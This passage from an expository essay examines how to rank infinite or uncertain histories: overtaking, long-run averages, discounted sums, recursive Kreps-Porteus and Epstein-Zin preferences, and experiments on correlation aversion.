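We can still rank some histories impartially without assigning them numbers. Meacham compares the candy cases by taking the difference for each baby and then adding the differences. The difference is 1 for the first baby and 0 for all the others, so the sum is 1, and leaving the candy alone is better. Economists compare histories with a similar rule called overtaking, under which one history is better than another if its running total is higher from some time on. Bowling and colleagues base their treatment of endless futures on this idea.

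Overtaking is sensitive to every period, and swapping two periods of a history doesn't change how it ranks that history. But it can't rank every pair of histories. Suppose one history is good in the first period, then alternates between two bad periods and two good ones, while another is the opposite in every period. The difference between their running totals is 1, 0, −1, 0, 1, and so on, so neither stays ahead.

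If we relax the rule so that a history only has to avoid falling behind, an early advantage can matter more than impartial people would like. The history good-bad-good-bad and so on is then better than bad-good-bad-good and so on, because its running total is sometimes ahead and never behind. Yet we can turn the first into the second by swapping each good period with the bad one after it. This takes infinitely many swaps, and impartiality as defined above covers only a finite number, so it doesn't rule out the ranking.

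Long-run averages rank these two histories equally, because both are good half the time. The long-run average also exists for any history whose running average converges. But adding a million years of misery before endless happiness doesn't change it. It is even unaffected by some changes that go on forever. If the only good periods are the first, fourth, ninth, sixteenth and so on, there are infinitely many of them, but they become so rare that the average is 0, the same as if no period were good.

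Discounted sums have the opposite fault of giving the distant future almost no weight. If period utilities lie between 0 and 1 and δ is 0.9, everything from period 100 onwards adds less than 0.0003 to the total. Graciela Chichilnisky calls a criterion a dictatorship of the present if, whenever it ranks one history above another, no change to sufficiently distant generations can reverse the ranking. Every discounted sum of bounded utilities fits this definition. Long-run averages are a dictatorship of the future, because no change to any finite number of early generations can reverse their rankings.

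Chichilnisky's alternative adds a discounted sum to a measure of the long-run level of well-being, so both the present and the distant future can affect the ranking. But this mixture violates stationarity, because putting the same state in front of two histories can reverse their ranking. The added state shrinks the difference between their discounted sums, while the difference between their long-run levels stays the same. A society that used the same mixture every year might therefore keep postponing a sacrifice to the next year.

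Asheim and colleagues keep stationarity but give up separability. They reject the condition on trade-offs between the first two periods, which turns Koopmans's recursive form into a sum. One of their objections to discounted sums comes from a standard model of an economy that depends on an exhaustible resource. In that model, maximizing a discounted sum at any positive discount rate leaves people in the far future badly off, even though it was possible to keep well-being from ever falling.

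In their alternative, the present counts only if it is worse off than the future. Let u be well-being in the first period and w the value of everything after it. The value of the whole history could be 0.1·u + 0.9·w if u is below w, and w otherwise. If the first generation is at 2 and all the others are at 5, the history is worth 4.7. If the first generation is at 5 and all the others are at 3, it is worth 3, and making the first generation better off adds nothing. The rule prevents gains to a better-off present from outweighing losses to the future, but many people would think that a gain for the first generation that harms no one should count for something.

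### A button that someone presses at some time

*An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* describes a simple preference that no discounted sum can represent. An agent gets a utility of 10 if it ever presses a button, however late, and −10 if it never does.

Suppose a discounted sum represented this preference, with δ below 1 and all period utilities between −B and B. Compare a history in which the agent first presses the button on day t with one in which it never does. They are the same before day t, so their totals can differ by at most

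2B·(δᵗ + δᵗ⁺¹ + δᵗ⁺² + …) = 2B·δᵗ/(1 − δ)

This limit shrinks towards zero as t increases. With B = 10 and δ = 0.9, it is about 1 on day 50 and about 0.005 on day 100. But all histories with a press are equally good, so they must have the same total, which must exceed the total for never pressing by some fixed amount. For a late enough press, the fixed amount is larger than the limit, so no such sum exists.

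Recording the past in the state does not help alone, since the proof requires only that the two histories have the same states before day t. Giving up discounting helps if the state also records whether the agent has pressed the button before. We can then assign 1 to the day of the first press and 0 to every other day, so the undiscounted total is 1 if the agent ever presses the button and 0 if it doesn't. The example is therefore an objection to discounting rather than to adding up the values of states.

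Defenders of discounting can reply that a preference like this is bad to have. Suppose the agent also gets a small bonus for waiting, which grows every day but never exceeds 1. Whatever day it plans to press the button, the next day would be better, but waiting forever is worst of all, so there is no best plan. *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* adds that no program can calculate the utility of every history, because a press could still come after any number of days without one.

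The essay still treats the preference as legitimate because an agent can act on it without evaluating whole histories. The agent needs only to estimate the probability that it will ever press the button, and it can revise that estimate each day. If waiting has no benefit, the agent will press the button at once to be certain that it gets pressed. But the essay concedes that if waiting has some benefit, the agent may wait forever, confident each day that it will press the button later.

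## Whether gambles over histories can be valued state by state

A discounted sum can rank every certain history correctly and still be wrong about lotteries, as it was for the cautious agent who preferred the coin toss that guaranteed one good period. That example had two periods, each either good (1) or bad (0), and two gambles on a fair coin:

- Gamble X gives good-good on heads and bad-bad on tails.
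- Gamble Y gives good-bad on heads and bad-good on tails.

In both gambles, each period has an even chance of being good. The expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values of its terms, so it depends only on the chances at each time and not on how outcomes at different times are connected. Every sum over states therefore gives X and Y the same expected value, whatever the weights and even if the period utility differs from one time to another.

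Without discounting, the agent who ranks lotteries by the expected square root of the total gives X a score of ½·√2, or about 0.71, and Y a score of 1.

Preferring Y to X is called correlation aversion. Richard (1975), in *Multivariate Risk Aversion, Utility Independence and Separable Utility Functions*, defined it as a new type of risk aversion that arises only when utility depends on more than one thing, such as the states at two different times. He also pointed out that additive utility functions cannot represent it. Larry Epstein and Stephen Tanny gave it its present name in a 1980 paper.

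A correlation-averse agent prefers Y to X even though X is the gamble that leads to even histories, so correlation aversion is not a dislike of uneven lives. It also differs from caution about gambles within a single period. If extra income adds less and less to u, an additive agent can be very cautious about gambles on this year's income and will still be indifferent between X and Y.

In this small world, indifference between X and Y is all that additivity requires. If the gambles are equally good, then U(good-good) + U(bad-bad) = U(good-bad) + U(bad-good). Rearranging gives

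U(good-good) − U(bad-good) = U(good-bad) − U(bad-bad)

The left side is how much a good first period adds to a history's utility when the second period is good, and the right side is how much it adds when the second period is bad. If the two are equal, we can write the utility of a history as a number for the first period plus a number for the second.

One argument says that a rational person should be indifferent between X and Y because they offer the same prospects at every time, and only the individual times matter. One objection is that X might leave a person with no good period at all. A hedonist can accept this objection and still hold that the total pleasure in a history measures how good that history is. The hedonist would then accept the sum for histories that are certain to occur but reject it for lotteries over histories.

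### When caution looks like discounting

Defenders of the sum can accommodate some correlation-averse agents by letting the discount factor vary, as the Markov reward theorem allows. Suppose an agent's utility for a history is

U = 1 − exp(−k·total reward)

where k is a positive number that is larger for more cautious agents. Let r₀ be the reward for the first state and R the total reward for the rest. Since exp(−k·(r₀ + R)) = exp(−k·r₀)·exp(−k·R), we can add and subtract exp(−k·r₀) to get

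U = [1 − exp(−k·r₀)] + exp(−k·r₀)·[1 − exp(−k·R)]

The last bracket is the utility of the rest of the history. So the utility of the whole history is a reward for the first state plus a multiplier times the utility of the rest, and both the reward and the multiplier depend only on the first state.

If k is 1, a good period has a reward of about 0.63 and a multiplier of 0.37, while a bad period has a reward of 0 and a multiplier of 1. Gamble X is then worth 0.43 and gamble Y 0.63. The agent prefers Y because a good period reduces the weight of everything after it. Good-bad and bad-good have the same utility, so the agent doesn't care when a single good period comes, and the multiplier reflects caution about the total rather than discounting for time.

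Epstein found a more general connection. In his model, where the multiplier depends on current consumption, people who become more impatient as they consume more are also averse to correlation between any two periods.

The exponential formula needs only one number per state, plus k, so it keeps much of the simplicity of the reduction claim. But Bowling and colleagues require multipliers between 0 and 1, and a state with a reward of −1 has a multiplier of about 2.7 when k is 1. Over a fixed number of periods, we can avoid this by adding the same constant to every reward. Endless futures are a bigger problem. The amount a state adds to utility and its multiplier always sum to 1, so an endless run of any state with a positive reward has a utility of exactly 1, however good the state is. Epstein's theorem about endless histories accordingly excludes this form.

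The square-root agent does not fit the same pattern. Suppose a good period had a reward r and a multiplier m for this agent. Futures with totals of 0, 1 and 2 have utilities of 0, 1 and 1.41. Putting a good period in front raises these to 1, 1.41 and 1.73. To fit the first two futures, r must be 1 and m must be 0.41. The third would then have a utility of 1 + 0.41·1.41, or about 1.59, instead of 1.73. Choosing a different zero and unit for the utilities doesn't help, because it doesn't change the ratios between their differences.

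This agent becomes less cautious as its total grows, as in the earlier choice between a certain 4 and a gamble on 0 or 9. A sum of state values can therefore rank its lotteries only if the state includes the running total.

Engineers used the exponential case long before anyone connected it with the reward hypothesis. Traeger (2012), in *Once Upon a Time Preference*, traces it to work on risk-sensitive control that began in 1973, in which a controller minimizes the expected exponential of its total cost. The controller behaves as if an opponent were working against it, so engineers also use such methods when they don't fully trust their model of the system.

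That early work did not discount future costs. If we put a discounted total into the exponential formula, the agent's caution changes as a gamble gets closer. Let k be 1 and δ be 0.5, and suppose the agent must choose between a certain reward of 1 and a coin toss for 4 or 0, both next period. Today the rewards count for half, so the certain reward has a utility of 0.39 and the toss 0.43, and the agent plans to take the toss. When the period arrives and the agent applies the same formula, the certain reward has a utility of 0.63 and the toss 0.49, so it takes the certain reward instead.

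### Separate attitudes to risk and time

In 1978, the economists David Kreps and Evan Porteus proposed a way for an agent to be cautious about the future without having to remember its past. The agent works backwards. At each time, it replaces the uncertain future with a certainty equivalent, the sure amount it finds exactly as good, and then adds the value of the present. A simple version is

value now = u(state now) + δ·(certainty equivalent of the value of the rest)

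If the future is certain, its certainty equivalent is its value, so the formula gives the ordinary discounted sum. The reduction claim therefore holds for the agent's preferences over every certain history. It fails for lotteries, because the certainty equivalent of a risky future can be lower than its expected value.

Suppose the agent doesn't discount, and calculates certainty equivalents by squaring the expected square root. Then X has a certainty equivalent of 0.71², or 0.5, and Y has a certainty equivalent of 1, so the agent prefers Y. *Recursive Preferences, Correlation Aversion, and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty* (2023) proves that agents of the Kreps-Porteus type have this preference exactly when they are averse to risk about future value. In both gambles the first period reveals the second, so the preference doesn't come from learning things sooner.

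In other choices, such an agent does care about when it learns the outcome. Suppose the first period is certain to be good and a coin toss decides the second. If the coin lands before the first period, the agent faces a total of 2 or 1, and the certainty equivalent is ((√2 + 1)/2)², or about 1.46. If it lands after the first period, the agent counts that period as 1 and then faces a gamble between 1 and 0, which has a certainty equivalent of 0.25, so the total value is 1.25. Both versions give the same even odds of good-good or good-bad, but the agent prefers the early toss.

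An agent that maximizes expected utility over histories can't have this preference, because it values a lottery only by its probability distribution over histories, and the two versions have the same distribution. Kreps and Porteus instead let agents have preferences over trees of events, which show when each piece of uncertainty is resolved. Their agents still use expected utility for uncertainty resolved at a single time, but not for lotteries over whole histories.

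Economists had a specific reason to want such a model, since a discounted sum ties people's aversion to risk to their willingness to shift consumption between periods. In 1989, Larry Epstein and Stanley Zin published a formula with a separate number for each attitude:

Uₜ = [(1 − δ)·cₜ^ρ + δ·μₜ^ρ]^(1/ρ)

μₜ = [expected value of Uₜ₊₁^α]^(1/α)

Here cₜ is consumption at time t and μₜ is the certainty equivalent of next period's utility. The number α determines the person's attitude to risk. Their relative risk aversion is 1 − α, which is 0 if they are indifferent to risk. The number ρ determines how willing they are to shift consumption over time. Their elasticity of intertemporal substitution is 1/(1 − ρ), which is higher the more willing they are. Both α and ρ are below 1, and a variant of the formula covers the case where ρ is 0.

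The Epstein-Zin formula ranks histories without risk in the same order as a discounted sum in which u(c) is c^ρ, or −c^ρ if ρ is negative. If α equals ρ, it also ranks lotteries by the expected value of that sum. If α is lower than ρ, the person dislikes risk more than variation over time and prefers uncertainty to be resolved early.

### What knowing early is worth

Learning about future income early is often useful, because people can then plan their spending. In these models, however, people prefer to learn early about consumption itself, which they can no longer change. Epstein, Farhi and Strzalecki (2014), in *How Much Would You Pay to Resolve Long-Run Risk?*, asked how strong this preference would be under the parameter values that economists use to explain the stock market.

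"How Much Would You Pay to Resolve Long-Run Risk?" uses an influential 2004 model by Ravi Bansal and Amir Yaron, in which small changes in consumption growth last for a long time. The person in the model has an elasticity of intertemporal substitution of 1.5. If their relative risk aversion is 7.5, they would give up 24 per cent of their consumption, now and in every later period, to have all the risk resolved next month, and 48 per cent to remove the risk altogether. If it is 10, the figures are 31 and 57 per cent. Learning the outcome sooner is therefore worth about half as much to them as having no risk.

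Epstein and colleagues find such payments implausible, although they admit that this is a matter of introspection. They also respond to the suggestion that people would pay to escape anxiety. Anxiety should matter more when the wait is longer, so people would become more willing to take the same gamble as its date approached, but the model rules out such changes. If growth in each period is independent of growth in the last, the payments fall to 6.8 and 9.5 per cent, but the model then explains less about the prices of shares and bonds. Choosing α close to ρ would also reduce the payments, but it would restore most of the link between risk and time that the formula was designed to break.

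In *Measuring Preferences Over the Temporal Resolution of Consumption Uncertainty*, Meissner and Pfeiffer (2017) tried to measure directly how much people would give up to resolve uncertainty early. They invited 61 people to three sessions over five weeks. At the second and third sessions, participants spent 90 minutes partly watching YouTube and partly moving sliders on a screen, a task chosen to be annoying. A coin toss determined how much of the third session they had to spend on the sliders. They could have the toss at the end of the first session or at the start of the third. Choosing the early toss meant doing extra work at the second session, and the researchers varied how much.

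On average, participants gave up 4.52 per cent of their viewing time for the early toss. Most were indifferent, and a minority with a strong preference accounted for most of the average. Meissner and Pfeiffer also measured each person's attitudes to risk and time, and used the Epstein-Zin formula to predict what that person would give up. The predictions were not significantly correlated with what people gave up. Choices about a few hours of sliders are a poor guide to what someone would pay to know their lifetime consumption, so the small average doesn't rule out the payments in the stock-market model. The lack of correlation counts more heavily against the formula, because the formula should apply to small stakes too.

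Traeger objects on normative grounds that a rational person shouldn't pay for information they cannot use. He also requires that the value of a history that involves no risk be a discounted sum, and that a person's ranking of lotteries over the future stay the same when all of them are delayed. He proves that if someone who meets these three requirements is also averse to risk about the total, δ must be 1.

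The exponential case shows why. Without discounting, a certain reward of 1 before a gamble raises the gamble's certainty equivalent by exactly 1, so it doesn't matter whether the toss comes before or after the reward. With a δ of 0.5, an early toss is a gamble over halved amounts. Halving the stakes more than halves what a cautious agent would give up to avoid the risk, so the agent prefers the early toss. Applying the exponential to the discounted total makes the agent indifferent to the timing, but then its caution changes as gambles approach, as in the choice between the certain 1 and the toss for 4.

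Traeger concludes that rational people don't discount for time alone, although uncertainty that grows with distance in time can still reduce the weight of future well-being. One could instead keep discounting and drop a different assumption. Epstein's agents discount, can be averse to correlation and never give up anything for information they can't use. This is possible because they don't rank histories by a discounted sum with a constant factor, even when the histories involve no uncertainty.

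### Experiments with gambles over time

Several experiments have offered people choices like the one between X and Y, with money in place of good and bad periods. In *Multiattribute Utility Theory, Intertemporal Utility and Correlation Aversion* (2016; journal version 2018), Andersen, Harrison and colleagues tested 413 people chosen to represent Danish adults. In a typical choice, one lottery paid 3,850 kroner on one date and 100 on another, with chance determining the order. The other paid either 3,850 kroner on both dates or 100 on both. Further questions measured each person's attitudes to delay and to risk on a single date.

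The researchers assumed that people maximize the expected value of their discounted total raised to the power 1 − η. This is the total itself if η is 0 and its square root if η is 0.5. They estimated η at 0.32, which differed significantly from 0. Someone with this η would score X at 0.80 and Y at 1. For an even chance of 3,850 or 100 kroner on both dates, the model implies that the average person would give up 1,522 kroner of the expected payment to avoid the risk. With the same attitude to risk on a single date but an η of 0, they would give up 910 kroner.

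This estimate depends on the formula, but the method in Rohde and Yu's *Intertemporal Correlation Aversion* (2022) doesn't need one. They asked 256 students in Rotterdam what certain payment today would be as good as receiving €5 or €10 on each of two dates. The two payments were always the same in one version, always different in another, and decided by separate tosses in a third. On average, students valued different payments more than identical ones, and the difference was between 5.6 and 8.0 per cent of the value they gave the version with separate tosses. But between 34 and 38 per cent showed no preference either way, and 12 to 17 per cent preferred identical payments.

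The version with separate tosses tests expected utility as well as additivity. It gives each of the four possible pairs of payments a 25 per cent chance, so it is equivalent to tossing a coin to choose between the version with identical payments and the version with different payments. Expected utility therefore implies that its value lies between theirs, even if the utility of a history is not a sum. A student who likes identical payments less than separate tosses should like different payments more than separate tosses. Only 32 to 42 per cent of students had attitudes that matched in this way.

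Rohde and Yu conclude that most of the students violated expected utility. The method may exaggerate how many did, because the certain payments on the students' lists went up in steps of €1, and the average difference between identical and different payments was also about €1. A student with a consistent but mild preference could easily show it in one comparison and not in the other. A careless answer about the separate tosses would also push the two measures in opposite directions, and the measures were negatively correlated.

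In Lanier, Miao and colleagues (2020), *Intertemporal Consumption with Risk*, 103 undergraduates made 41 decisions about how to divide 100 tokens among four assets, whose prices changed each time. Each asset paid out only if a coin landed on a particular side, and only on one date, either one week or nine weeks later. The researchers calculated how much of their budget participants must have wasted if they had preferences of a given kind. For nearly 80 per cent of participants, the choices fitted some utility function that favours earlier payments and treats both sides of the coin alike, with at most 5 per cent wasted. Only 22.3 per cent met this standard when the utility function also had to be indifferent to correlation, compared with more than 75 per cent when it had to be correlation averse instead.

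Lanier and colleagues also describe what a discounted sum predicts about gambles on dates. With a discount factor of 0.9, an even chance of waiting one or three periods for a payment is worth about 0.815 times the payment, while waiting two periods for certain is worth only 0.81 times as much as the payment. A discounted sum always favours the uncertain date in such choices, but an earlier experiment found that people often prefer the certain one. Taking the square root of the total would not explain this preference, because the square root of a constantly discounted payment also falls by a constant factor each period. Explaining it would take a stronger aversion to risk.

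People may also prefer negatively correlated payments for reasons other than caution about the total. *Toward an Attentional Model of Time Discounting* (2025) derives this preference, called correlation aversion, from the way people shift their attention between dates. But the model can also produce the opposite preference, depending on one of its parameters, so the experiments are only weak evidence for it so far.

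A more serious difficulty is that people can save money. Suppose someone's well-being in each period is the square root of what they spend, their total well-being is the sum over two periods, and they can move money freely between the periods. A gamble that pays either €5 in both periods or €10 in both, with equal chances, leaves them with €10 or €20 to spend in all. A gamble that pays €5 in one period and €10 in the other always leaves them with €15. If they divide their money equally between the periods, their expected total well-being is about 5.40 under the first gamble and 5.48 under the second. They therefore prefer the second gamble, even though their total well-being is just the sum of their well-being in each period.

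Lanier and colleagues defend using money by citing evidence that people tend to spend modest gains soon after receiving them. To the extent that people do this, the experiments count against the discounted sum. A cleaner test would offer X and Y in something people can't save, such as the slider tasks and YouTube viewing that Meissner and Pfeiffer used to study the timing of information.
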